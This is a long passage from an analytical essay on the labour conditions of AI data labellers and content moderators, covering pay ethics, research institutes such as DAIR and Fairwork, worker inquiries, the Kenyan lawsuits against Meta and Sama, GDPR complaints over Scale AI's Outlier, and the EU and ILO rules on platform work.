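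Pidoux and colleagues use Honneth to explain what African moderators are asking for. Some vendors use the title "customer service representative" in contracts for people who also moderate posts and label data. Moderation takes knowledge of languages, politics and local slang, but employers treat it as unskilled. Of the 63 respondents who described problems at work, 43 reported limited chances of promotion and 40 reported unclear expectations. The researchers also criticise the sympathetic description of these workers as "invisible" or an "underclass", because it can undermine their claim to be professionals.

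A researcher could support this account by comparing job titles with actual duties, pay with qualifications, and workers' responsibility with their say over instructions. The remedy is to treat data work as an occupation, with training, promotion and credit. Doubling pay would help, because higher pay is one form of esteem, but a worker with a misleading job title and no right to question an instruction would still lack standing.

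Pidoux and colleagues, like moderators in earlier research, want employers to recognise mental resilience as a skill, but this part of their argument could backfire. TaskUs already screens applicants for resilience, and an employer who rewards people for enduring terrible material has less reason to reduce their exposure to it. A company can also rename its annotators "experts" without changing anything else. And if fair treatment depends on skill, people who mark tomatoes in pictures of salad have a weaker claim to it than moderators do, even though they also need to live on their wages.

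### A project that paid ten times the usual rate

No company has run the doubling test, but Tattle Civic Tech, a small Indian organisation that makes datasets for detecting online abuse, went well beyond it. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes two of Tattle's projects, which the lead author followed for eight months in 2024 and helped run.

In one Tattle project, 23 social workers, journalists, psychologists and others wrote Hindi prompts to test whether chatbots respond safely to hate and sexual violence. They met online for six 90-minute workshops, at most one a week to limit their exposure, and could see a trauma counsellor. Tattle paid 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual Indian rate, and later shared out money left in the budget. The contributors also influenced the categories, persuading Tattle to consider sexual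 violence in general, not only "sex-related crimes". On the other project, a list of abusive words, contributors added a label for slurs that demean a profession, because some insults also degrade sex workers.

Most contributors were satisfied with the pay, although one past contributor had declined to take part because it was too low. Payment did not settle who should control the results, and Tattle could not decide whether to charge social media companies for the list of slurs, share any income with contributors, or let them withdraw their work later. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Margaret Walker, who holds that to repair a wrong, those responsible must acknowledge it and answer to the people they harmed. The researchers argue that better datasets might prevent some abuse, but that for repair, victims must be able to hold platforms to account.

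Most contributors wanted less control than this theory would give them. They thought Tattle should make the decisions, and many would have let platforms use the data for free if it protected women and queer people even slightly. Only one pressed for more independence. Perhaps the others saw no realistic alternative. One contributor called the arrangement unfair but said that refusing to deal with big technology companies was "not an option".

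The tasks, the support and the contributors' role also differed from normal data work, and some contributors had secure jobs elsewhere, so this was not a clean test of pay. Paying all 23 contributors to attend every workshop would have cost about $4,200, or just over $2 for each of the planned 2,000 prompts. Tattle learned that funders would probably consider this approach too expensive for larger datasets.

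### Better than no job at all

High standards can therefore mean fewer jobs, and defenders of low-paid work base their main argument on this. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has defended sweatshops using what Wertheimer named the "non-worseness claim". According to this claim, a deal can't be morally worse than no deal if the employer had no duty to hire anyone, both sides gain, both consent, and nobody else suffers. Nobody blames the thousands of companies that have never hired anyone in Kenya, so it seems odd to blame one that offers people there a badly paid job they prefer to their alternatives. When Sama ended its work for OpenAI, its labellers became poorer.

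Most philosophers of exploitation doubt the claim that exploiting people is no worse than neglecting them, partly because it would excuse those who sell generators at inflated prices after a disaster. A post on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians points out that if the claim is true, neglecting poor people may be worse than we thought.

The argument about bargaining power is a good reply to one part of the defence, the non-worseness claim. That claim compares a low-paid job with no job, but a company that needs labels could also pay more. The Mechanical Turk results suggest that some clients could pay much more and still profit. This shows that the deal is unfair, but not that workers would be better off without it, and Zwolinski can accept that the deal is unfair.

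It also leaves open what governments should do. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* raises the possibility that we should sometimes allow wrongdoing because stopping it would do more harm. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, provide some support for this. They modelled an online market where workers apply for short-term jobs, and found that rules which raise labour costs leave both workers and clients worse off, because clients post fewer jobs and hire less often. But workers in that market already keep a meaningful share of the gains, partly because the average client considers only 18 applicants. On Mechanical Turk, clients set the pay and few workers leave when it falls. A moderate minimum rate in such a market need not reduce employment, according to standard economic theory. The case against minimum rates is therefore much stronger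 for freelance marketplaces than for micro-task platforms.

Concealed risks are a stronger objection to the non-worseness claim because they undermine its conditions. A moderator who develops severe PTSD may be worse off than if the job had never existed, and people can't properly consent to material that nobody has described. They also can't judge the harm to others if they don't know what their labels are for, as with the Appen workers who unknowingly contributed to a military project. This reply applies to the most dangerous and secretive jobs, but not to someone who knowingly labels street scenes at home. It is also weaker once workers have seen the material. Some of Sama's labellers knew what they were reading and still objected to the work ending, although they could not have known how long the effects would last.

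The last reply is that workers accept these jobs only because past injustice has left them with worse alternatives. The philosopher Hillel Steiner argues that an employer exploits a worker when an earlier injustice lets the employer gain more, and the worker less, than they otherwise would. On this view, it does not matter who committed the injustice, so a platform could exploit Venezuelans even if their own government had wrecked the economy.

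Zwolinski answers with the example of a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The builder profits from an injustice without exploiting anyone. A platform that pays Venezuelans the same rate as everyone else could make a similar defence, but one that pays them less because they are desperate could not. Background injustice explains why a worker's consent does not make a deal fair. It doesn't determine how much a platform owes its workers, or how much of that responsibility belongs to the governments that left them with so few choices.

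## Institutes that study AI labour and how they work

Many critics of the data industry work at a small group of institutes in the United States, Germany and Britain. The institutes share some staff and funders, and they all care about who holds power over AI. But they disagree about existential risk and study workplaces in quite different ways.

### Three American institutes

Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after she lost her job as co-leader of Google's ethical AI team. She wanted it to be independent of the big technology companies, so it depends on grants. According to CS&S, a non-profit that supports data projects, its first funders were the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) announced nearly $200,000 more. The MacArthur Foundation's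 *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records $800,000 in 2025, and the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 in 2026. DAIR's main work on labour is the Data Workers' Inquiry, led by Milagros Miceli, the sociologist who did the fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia.

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched the AI Now Institute at New York University in November 2017, a year before Crawford and Vladan Joler published their map of the Amazon Echo. AI Now has since left the university and concentrates on public policy. In 2018 it proposed that government agencies publish assessments of an algorithm's likely effects, similar to the environmental assessments done by builders. Its two directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, have advised the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator.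 Labour is only part of AI Now's programme, which also covers national security. The MacArthur Foundation announced $2 million for the national security work in *10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*.

The same announcement names Data & Society, which the researcher danah boyd founded in New York in 2014 with start-up money from Microsoft. Its labour research has dealt more with how employers use software to monitor and manage staff than with annotation.

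### Institutes in Berlin and Oxford

A group of universities and research centres set up the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin in 2017 to study digital society, and the German research ministry has funded it since then. Miceli works at both the institute and DAIR, and the ministry and DAIR jointly funded the Data Workers' Inquiry.

Fairwork began in 2018 as a joint project of the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. Its funders include the German development ministry, through the agency GIZ. Fairwork initially rated companies such as taxi and delivery platforms. It published its first report on an AI vendor, Sama, in 2023. It has recently become a separate non-profit that certifies companies.

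AlgorithmWatch, set up in Berlin in 2016, is closer to a campaign group than a university institute and gets much of its money from foundations. It develops methods for assessing how AI affects fundamental rights and publishes investigations, including reporting on the platform Outlier.

### Where they stand on existential risk

DAIR is the sharpest critic of safety research. When a 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development, Gebru and three co-authors replied that the risks it described were hypothetical and that longtermism was a dangerous ideology. DAIR also holds that AI is not inevitable and that its harms are preventable. On this view, people who warn about a coming superintelligence give the companies building it too much credit and draw attention away from what those companies already do.

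AI Now's main concern is corporate power. It argued in its 2023 report that any meaningful reform of the technology industry has to address the concentration of power in a few companies. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction could agree, since a few companies are also building the systems they fear. AI Now's priority therefore conflicts with safety research mainly when the two compete for regulators' time, or when a safety measure would strengthen the largest companies.

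AlgorithmWatch has the most fully argued position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously and accepts that future people matter morally. But they reject the idea that policy should concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities. They think people who treat AGI as inevitable stop asking whether society wants it. They also distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk, which rest on experts' opinions about something that has never happened.

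Loi and colleagues' criticism of the idea that AGI is inevitable fits some company executives better than safety researchers. They cite an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, as an example of the pessimistic version of this idea. But the article calls for shutting down AI development, which would be pointless if AGI were inevitable.

Loi and colleagues say that work on present accountability and long-term safety could in theory inform each other. But they argue that longtermists calculate that preventing extinction matters more than anything else, and that genuine dialogue is impossible while such calculations dominate. This is a fair worry about funders who rank every project that way, but it applies less to safety researchers who test today's chatbots for dangerous behaviour.

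They also suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate, and so unable to deal with a threat to human survival. They acknowledge that claims about how longtermists neglect such risks need more research. But if the danger is real, even a strict longtermist has a reason to fund AlgorithmWatch's work, which makes cooperation with longtermists look easier.

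The other three institutes are not known for taking a side on whether AI could one day threaten humanity. Fairwork's standards for pay and contracts make sense either way, and the researchers at Data & Society and the Weizenbaum Institute study too many subjects to need a common view.

### The Data Workers' Inquiry

In 1880 Karl Marx published 100 questions for French workers, arguing that only they could fully describe the conditions they endured. Socialist groups later developed this into the workers' inquiry, in which workers design and carry out research on their own workplace. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (2025), by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, explains how they adapted it to data work.

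The organisers first recruited people they knew from years of contact with data workers. Recruits had to do data work and be involved in organising their colleagues in some way. This second requirement was partly for safety, because people with organising experience were more likely to understand the risks and know people who could help. Each recruit agreed to 50 to 70 hours of research over two to three months at €35 an hour, the wage of a junior researcher at a German university, for a total of €1,750 to €2,450. Oskarina Fuentes, the Venezuelan in Medellín who earns 5 to 25 US cents a task, would have to complete at least 140 tasks to earn as much as she did for an hour of research.

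The recruits then took classes in research methods and data management, and each had an adviser from the organising team, usually someone who spoke their language. The recruits chose their own research questions and interviewed or surveyed their colleagues. Each inquiry had a budget for paying interviewees, artists and translators.

After analysing their material, the workers decided how to present it. Local lawyers checked every piece before publication. The workers own what they produced, and others may reuse it with credit, so a worker who has told a painful story once doesn't have to repeat it to every journalist. The organisers then helped workers use the results to press for better conditions.

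Between 2023 and 2025, 25 workers took part, from Syria, Lebanon, Venezuela, Colombia, Germany, Brazil, France, Spain, Nigeria and Kenya. They produced 21 works, including comics, podcasts, films and written reports. (The project's website counts 19 workers and nine countries.)

Three moderators at Telus Digital in Germany, who review posts for Meta, rewrote Marx's questionnaire and used it to interview colleagues for a podcast. They named both companies despite strict non-disclosure agreements. They hid their identities with pseudonyms and altered voices, and spoke German because their accents in English might have identified them. Miceli later read their demands aloud at a hearing in the European Parliament.

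Botlhokwa Ranta, a former moderator at Sama in Nairobi, interviewed migrant women there about gender-based violence and their dependence on work visas. She learned that a group of dismissed migrant workers had no way to get home. She and the organisers set up a fund that paid for passports and tickets for 11 women. But hearing accounts of sexual violence retraumatised her, and the organisers had to bring in a therapist.

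The Data Workers' Inquiry publishes other findings on its website. Mophat Okinyi documented how Remotasks, Scale AI's labelling platform, shut down thousands of African workers' accounts in March 2024. Alexis Chávez found that being paid in gift cards makes Amazon Mechanical Turk workers more dependent on the platform, especially in countries with unstable economies. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan reported on trauma and drug dependency among Meta's moderators in Nairobi.

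The recruitment rule limits what such findings can prove. People who already organise their colleagues probably have more grievances than most, and a sample of 25 can't show how common a problem is. Surveys of data workers often have the same weakness. Pidoux and colleagues distributed their questionnaire through a moderators' union, and *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed workers through a messaging channel run by a Kenyan workers' collective. A random sample would require a full list of workers, which the vendors hold.

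One of the inquiry's stated principles is to support organising, and it doesn't claim to be independent of campaigns. This probably affects which questions people ask, and a worker whose office was well run would have had little reason to join. The organisers also influenced the results by helping to edit and structure the works, which Miceli and colleagues admit risked diluting the workers' voices. Still, participants did not simply repeat the organisers' politics. One supported free-market policies and criticised socialism, and the moderators in Germany complained in their podcast that their own union had given them no legal protection.

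The method's main practical advantage is that it doesn't require employers' permission. But readers usually can't compare a worker's account with company records, and sometimes can't tell which company it concerns. Fuentes and the colleagues she consulted decided not to name the platforms in her animated film. This protected Fuentes and her colleagues but left outsiders unable to check the claims.

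### How Fairwork scores a company

Fairwork gives each company a score from 0 to 10, with two points available for each of five principles. A company can earn the second point for a principle only if it has earned the first. In its latest ratings for online work, Fairwork (2025) assessed 16 platforms. The table shows how many earned each point.

| Principle | First point | Platforms | Second point | Platforms |
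|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pays on time for all completed work | 7 | Pays at least the local minimum wage | 4 |
| Conditions | Limits overwork and excessive competition | 9 | Reduces health and safety risks | 7 |
| Contracts | Has clear and fair terms | 7 | Terms match how people really work | 6 |
| Management | Lets workers appeal decisions | 8 | Prevents discrimination and explains how it allocates work | 3 |
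| Representation | Recognises workers' right to organise | 6 | Bargains or shares control with workers | 0 |

Fairwork's researchers begin with public documents, such as a platform's terms of use. They then ask managers for evidence and survey workers. For these ratings they surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries, about 49 per platform, and paid them at least the British minimum wage. The core team decides the scores together, and other members of the network review them.

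ComeUp, Elharefa and Translated, which mainly sell freelance services or translation, shared the top score of 8. The platforms best known for data work scored much lower, with Appen at 3, Remotasks at 2, Clickworker at 1, and Mechanical Turk and Microworkers at 0. A zero means that Fairwork couldn't find enough evidence that the platform met any of the ten standards, which doesn't prove that it breaks all of them.

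Cooperative companies therefore have an advantage, because they can supply evidence that outsiders can't find. Seven of the 16 platforms had managers in a working group that Fairwork set up in 2024. These seven platforms scored 6.6 on average, compared with 1.2 for the other nine. Better employers may also be more willing to join such a group, and some members improved their policies after talking to Fairwork. The scores alone don't show how much each of these factors contributed to the gap.

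The Fairwork score of Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform, rose from 1 to 8 after it made 14 changes to its terms, including a minimum wage policy and a right to appeal. But Mahmoud, a student who works on Elharefa, says in the same report that the platform has no effective way to resolve disputes. He may have been describing the time before the changes. Fairwork says that someone still needs to check whether the new rules help workers in practice. Across all the platforms, 40% of the workers surveyed didn't know they could appeal, so a written right may do little for them.

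The best score in the previous ratings, by Fairwork (2023), was only 5. The rise since then can't all be counted as progress, because Fairwork has revised its standards and two of the five highest-scoring platforms, Translated and Creative Words, were not in the 2023 ratings.

Fairwork overestimates its own effect. It says that the 56 changes platforms made for the 2025 ratings, which include a redesign of ComeUp's homepage, will affect about two million workers. It got this figure by adding up the number of people registered on the eight platforms concerned, but Kässi and colleagues found that most people who register on online labour platforms never get any work.

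### Inside a vendor's office

Fairwork assesses AI vendors against a similar set of principles. For its report on Appen's office in Cavite, in the Philippines, Fairwork (2025) visited the site, surveyed 129 of about 1,400 data workers and interviewed 14. Appen's managers emailed the invitation to staff, but interested workers gave the researchers a private address so that the company would not know who had taken part. Outside reviewers scored an anonymised summary of the evidence, then met the research team to agree on a provisional score. Appen could respond with more documents before Fairwork gave it a final score of 4 out of 10.

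Appen earned a point because the basic daily wage was about 15% above the legal minimum. It missed the point for a living wage after a dispute over how to define one. Appen wanted to apply the living wage estimate of the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group, to a whole family's earnings. IBON said each worker should earn that much, since nobody knows how many people in a family have jobs. Of the workers surveyed, 57% worried most or all of the time about covering their living costs.

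Appen also lost both points for conditions, even though it had introduced counselling, ten extra days of leave for moderators and a tool to blur images. Moderators sometimes had to remove the blur to judge an image properly, and workers described heavy pressure to meet daily targets. Fairwork withheld credit for Appen's policy because of this evidence from workers.

This kind of access depends on a company's consent. When a platform refuses to cooperate with the public ratings, Fairwork can still score it using public documents and workers' answers. Its new certification scheme, however, requires a company to apply and open its projects to inspection. Fairwork also offers confidential audits, and publishes reports on certified companies only where publication is agreed. It says it has no commercial stake in the result, and companies may well reveal more when they don't fear bad publicity.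 But the companies with the worst conditions have the least reason to apply, and the public may never learn what a confidential audit found. Even the published report on Tinkogroup, Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026), discusses the firm's practices without giving a score.

### What a questionnaire would miss

Fairwork can read contracts and find terms that workers may not have noticed and so couldn't report in a survey. At Tinkogroup, trainees worked for two months on a verbal agreement, although they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A clause in the firm's later contract could have made workers liable for unfinished work if the firm ended their contracts. Fairwork persuaded the firm to change that clause, but another still let Tinkogroup end a contract "for any reason".

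Workers' inquiries are better than surveys at finding problems that nobody thought to ask about. Ranta knew about migrant women's dependence on visas because she was a migrant herself. Participants disagreed about what to call themselves. Some moderators in Kenya saw themselves as tech workers, while those in Germany insisted that they were data workers. A group of platform labellers wanted to be distinguished from moderators, who they thought had better legal protection. Researchers who write a questionnaire have to choose one of these descriptions, and may put off people who reject it. They can avoid some of these mistakes by involving workers early. For example, union members helped Pidoux and colleagues adjust the wage brackets in their questionnaire to local salaries.

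The two methods can give different pictures of the same company. Fairwork gave Remotasks two points in 2025, one of them for limiting overwork and insecurity through measures such as automatically offering people a second project when their first ran out of tasks. Okinyi's inquiry dealt with the African workers whose accounts Remotasks had closed the year before. Both pictures can be accurate, since a platform may treat its current workers better after dropping thousands of others. But for 11 of its 16 platforms, Fairwork recruited survey participants through the platform's own website, where it could not have reached anyone whose account the platform had already closed.

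## Unions, lawsuits and rules for data work

Researchers can expose bad conditions, but they can't make a company change them. Data workers have tried to force changes by forming unions and going to court, and governments have begun to write rules for work through online platforms. All of these efforts are harder because the AI company that pays for the data and decides how workers should label it is seldom their legal employer.

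### Organising a scattered workforce

Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day at his laptop in Kenya, labelling pornography frame by frame. Then he started a second job as the person behind AI sex chatbots, exchanging messages with lonely people who he suspected were in the United States. He developed insomnia and PTSD, and eventually quit. According to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), he is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan organisation that campaigns for better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. In February 2026 the association held one of its largest events, in a Nairobi park, to sign up members and help them tell their stories.

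Recruiting members is a long way from winning a contract, and Fairwork found no platform in its latest ratings that bargained with workers.

Unions get much of their power from members' ability to stop work together. Moderators in one office can find each other easily, and a strike there quickly causes problems for the vendor. Platform workers log in from home and may know their colleagues only as usernames. Scale AI's platform Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to the privacy group noyb, cited in Rijo (2026), *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*. If 1,000 stopped work, the platform would lose about 0.1% of its pool. A few dozen specialists in a rare language or a branch of medicine might have more leverage, because a client would struggle to replace them.

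Competition law can also hinder collective bargaining by data workers. In the United States, employees can bargain together over wages, but the law may treat independent contractors who agree on a minimum price as a cartel. The European Commission said in 2022 that it would not apply competition rules in this way to self-employed people who work alone through platforms.

Secrecy clauses isolate workers further. O'Sullivan (2025) reports in *“Magic” AI Is Exploiting Data Labour in the Global South* that Milagros Miceli has seen people forgo psychological or legal help because someone told them that asking for it would breach their non-disclosure agreement. A court might well refuse to enforce an agreement that way, but workers who are afraid to consult a lawyer won't find this out.

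Workers also fear losing their income. Uchechukwu Ajuzieogu, who runs an investigative publication, told O'Sullivan that he had documented cases in which all platforms blacklisted would-be organisers within 48 hours. That would require competing platforms to share names very quickly, so the claim needs stronger support than one person's account. There is better evidence that a platform can close a worker's account without explaining why.

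Office workers in Europe have more formal options. Employees in Germany can elect a works council, which the employer must consult before dismissing anyone. The council also has a say over working hours, health protection and technology that monitors staff. Employees at TikTok and the vendors Majorel and Telus have set up works councils, according to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, which also mentions the first strikes by content moderators in Spain.

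In Germany, unions can call strikes but works councils cannot. In July 2025 the union ver.di called a strike of TikTok's moderators in Berlin over a plan to replace about 150 people with AI and outside contractors. German law lets a works council negotiate the terms of such redundancies but not veto them. Works councils also don't help freelancers on a platform, who have no common workplace in which to elect one.

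Data Workers United, which started in late November 2026, tries to connect people across these divisions. DAIR and the Berlin organisation Superrr set it up with data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the United States. More than a hundred people attended the first online meeting. One attendee asked how to organise where no community exists yet, and an experienced Venezuelan worker advised them to start talking to others and collecting information.

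Over the next two years the network plans to offer training, connect workers and support them in labour disputes. It hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027. Its money comes from a fund in the philanthropic network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Its badly paid members therefore don't have to finance it, but it depends on a donor, unlike a union funded by members' fees.

Even a strong union at a vendor would bargain with a company that may lose its client. In April 2026 Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after its contract with Meta ended, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama said it had tried to keep the work. Kenyan law entitles redundant employees to at least 15 days' pay for each full year of service, so someone with two years of service would be guaranteed about a month's wages.

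### Does Meta answer for Sama's moderators?

Former moderators in Kenya have therefore sued the client as well as the vendor. Hellerstein (2023) reports in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that Sama once provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated posts there, lost his job in 2019 after trying to form a union. In 2022 he sued Sama and Meta in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court.

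A second case followed in March 2023, after Sama decided to stop moderating for Facebook and lay off about 260 people. The claimants, who eventually numbered 185, argued that the layoffs were unlawful and that Majorel, the vendor that took over the work, had refused to hire people from Sama.

Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no power over it, because it was a foreign company that did not trade in Kenya. It also denied ever having employed the moderators. In February 2023 the court refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case. In June, in the second case, Judge Byram Ongaya found provisionally that Meta was the moderators' main employer and that Sama was only its agent. He reasoned that the moderators did Meta's work, used Meta's technology and had to meet Meta's standards of accuracy. He ordered the companies to provide medical and psychological care while the case continued.

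This reasoning fits other researchers' finding that the client's definitions usually prevail in data work. But every company that outsources work sets some standards. If that were enough to make it an employer, a bank would employ the staff of any call centre that answered its phones. The moderators have a stronger case than call-centre staff if Meta controlled their work from day to day, for instance by deciding which posts they saw and how fast they had to review them. A trial would have to establish how much of this Meta decided and how much Sama did.

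In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals and allowed both cases to proceed. By then Motaung had spent more than two years establishing that a Kenyan court could hear his claim against Meta. The ruling did not decide whether Meta owed anyone compensation. The psychiatric reports that the moderators filed that December concern how badly they were hurt, not which company is responsible.

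Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the dispute over responsibility was still going on in November 2026. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that over 100 former workers also want accountability for conditions they call exploitative. Another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of them, under the code name MAE, accuses Meta and Sama of intimidation and of dismissing people who did not comply.

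They are claiming 120 million shillings each, or roughly $930,000. A moderator on $500 a month would need about 155 years to earn that much, so most of the money must be for injury and violated rights rather than lost pay. An award of that size would give AI companies a strong reason to check what happens at their vendors. It could also lead them to buy data from countries where workers are less able to sue.

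Another Kenyan court ruling may help workers who would prefer to bargain. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that it gave outsourced workers the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. The ruling is not specific to data work. Its value to annotators will depend on whether such an agreement exists, and a company that buys labels from abroad may have no unionised staff in Kenya.

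### The complaints about Outlier

Workers can bring claims under European data protection law whether or not they are employees. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects anyone whose personal data a company handles, and it can apply to foreign companies that monitor people in the EU. On 27 October 2026, Vienna-based noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI on behalf of Outlier workers. It announced them in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*.

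One complaint is about tracking. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), a Dutch worker recorded the connections that Outlier made on 22 May and found trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms. A lawyer for noyb asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" According to the French complaint, one tool logged cursor movements and typing. Researchers told Reuters that such records could be used to replay a work session.

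Workers also object to repeated identity checks by the firm Persona, which involve official documents and video of their faces. Four of them say they asked Scale AI for their personal data and never got an answer. These requests could matter to anyone trying to organise, because the records might show how the platform scored a worker or why it suspended them.

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and requires contributors to consent to them. It said it needs the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people correctly. Some of this is reasonable, since a client who pays for a doctor's judgment needs to know that a doctor gave it. But fraud prevention does not explain why an advertising network should receive data from a workplace.

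Although the company appeals to consent, it uses a different legal basis for a separate tool that takes a picture of the worker's screen about once a minute on some projects. A five-hour session would produce about 300 pictures, which may include private messages or other tabs. In a notice examined in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), Scale AI says that it does not rely on consent under the GDPR for this tool. It relies instead on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires a company to weigh its needs against people's rights.

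Workers can refuse the screenshots, but they then lose access to paid sessions on those projects. Consent is valid under the GDPR only if people are free to refuse, so Scale AI may have good legal reasons not to rely on it here. If regulators decide the trackers needed consent, they will have to ask how freely workers can give it when their income is at stake.

No regulator has ruled yet. Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single authority is in charge, and the complaints went to regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. As Rijo notes, the complaints are all against Scale AI alone. They do not cover the AI companies that buy Outlier's data, although Meta has owned 49% of Scale AI since June 2025.

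### The European directive and the ILO convention

Two new sets of rules deal directly with platform work. The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The second is the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention (No. 193), a treaty from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. The ILO adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions.

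Both cover work done online. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) gives data labelling and content moderation as examples of work under the convention, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* also includes data work. Eurofound (2026), an EU agency that studies working conditions, confirms that the convention applies to self-employed people as well as employees.

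| Problem | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| False self-employment | Presumes employment if the facts show that the platform controls the work; the platform may try to disprove it | Status depends mainly on the facts of work and pay |
| Low pay | Sets no rate, but workers who count as employees get the national minimum wage where there is one | Minimum wage for employees; governments only have to consider one for the self-employed |
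| Suspended accounts | A human must decide, and the platform must explain in writing | Workers can request a written explanation and a review with human involvement |
| Harm to health | Platforms must assess the risks of their automated systems to employees, including psychological ones | All workers may leave work that puts them in serious and imminent danger |
| Isolation | Platforms must let workers contact each other privately | Guarantees freedom of association |

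The directive's rule on private contact could be especially useful to data workers, since it would help them find colleagues they now know only as usernames. But the directive protects only people who work in the EU, so it doesn't cover an annotator in Nairobi, even if the platform and the client are both European. Workers in a country that has missed the deadline will also have trouble relying on it against a private company, because a directive normally creates duties for companies only through national law.

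The convention could reach much further, but it binds only countries that ratify it. The United States and New Zealand voted against it, while Britain and Bangladesh were among those that abstained. Its wording also leaves governments a lot of discretion. De Stefano (2026), a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, analyses the convention article by article in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* and often reads unclear passages in workers' favour.

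De Stefano thinks the right to leave dangerous work should protect online workers from harmful content. The right applies only when there is an "imminent and serious danger" to life or health. This condition fits a courier in a storm better than a moderator whose trauma builds up over months, and a platform could argue that no single video meets it. He also thinks the ban on closing accounts on "unlawful" grounds covers arbitrary closures. A court might accept this where national law already requires contracting parties to act in good faith, but elsewhere the protection could be weaker.

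The convention's biggest gap is probably pay. It requires governments to ensure that platforms pay people on time and in full, but it doesn't give self-employed annotators a right to a minimum rate. Asian Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* calls the definitions and scope a win for workers, but says that labour groups had to give up or dilute other demands. The ILO also ran out of time to finish a companion recommendation with more detailed guidance.

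The convention may not cover some of the most badly injured data workers. It defines a platform as an entity that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at a client's request. Outlier and Amazon Mechanical Turk easily fit this definition. A vendor that employs salaried moderators in an office may not, unless it manages them through such systems.

To keep responsibility from getting lost in a chain of contractors, the treaty requires governments that permit intermediaries between a platform and its workers to determine which of them has which duties. But the AI company at the top of the chain is usually a "recipient or requestor" of the service under the treaty, not a platform or an intermediary. A government could therefore ratify the treaty without giving OpenAI or Google any new duty to the people who label their data.

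### What buyers can require

A client can take on such duties voluntarily by writing them into its contracts. In 2022, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, published guidelines on buying data work. It recommends that companies pay everyone above the local living wage, try out a task before launching it, choose suitable workers, test the instructions and give workers a regular way to communicate with the company. With a trial run, for example, a client would soon have found that workers need more than five minutes to check a three-hour video.

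Google DeepMind worked with the Partnership on AI to put these guidelines into practice and published a case study with it, which shows that a large developer can use them. To show that its vendors comply, a company would also have to name them, publish what their workers earn once unpaid time is counted, and allow independent checks. Google's code of conduct for suppliers covers wages and working hours, but it doesn't show whether suppliers comply. Meta likewise says that its contracts set out expectations about counselling and pay, but moderators are suing it over both.

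Raising workers' pay need not cost a client much. If Sama had doubled its most junior labellers' take-home pay of $1.32 an hour and passed on the whole cost, the hourly rate OpenAI paid would have risen from $12.50 to $13.82, or by about 11%, plus any extra tax. But paying a vendor more doesn't guarantee that workers will get the money, so the contract would have to specify their wages.

However, a client that specifies wages can look like an employer. From 2019 Google required its American suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance. When it dropped the requirement in 2024, it stressed that it did not employ its suppliers' workers. The American labour board had recently found that Google jointly employed a contractor's staff at YouTube Music. The Kenyan judge also relied on Meta's control over the work. If courts identify employers in this way, a company that sets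 high standards for its vendors takes on more legal risk than one that sets none.

Legislators could remove this perverse incentive by making large clients legally responsible for basic working conditions at their vendors, whether or not the clients interfere. A company that can audit labels for accuracy can also audit payslips, though a small firm buying a few thousand labels online could fairly object that it can't supervise every subcontractor.

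### Data workers in AI safety rules

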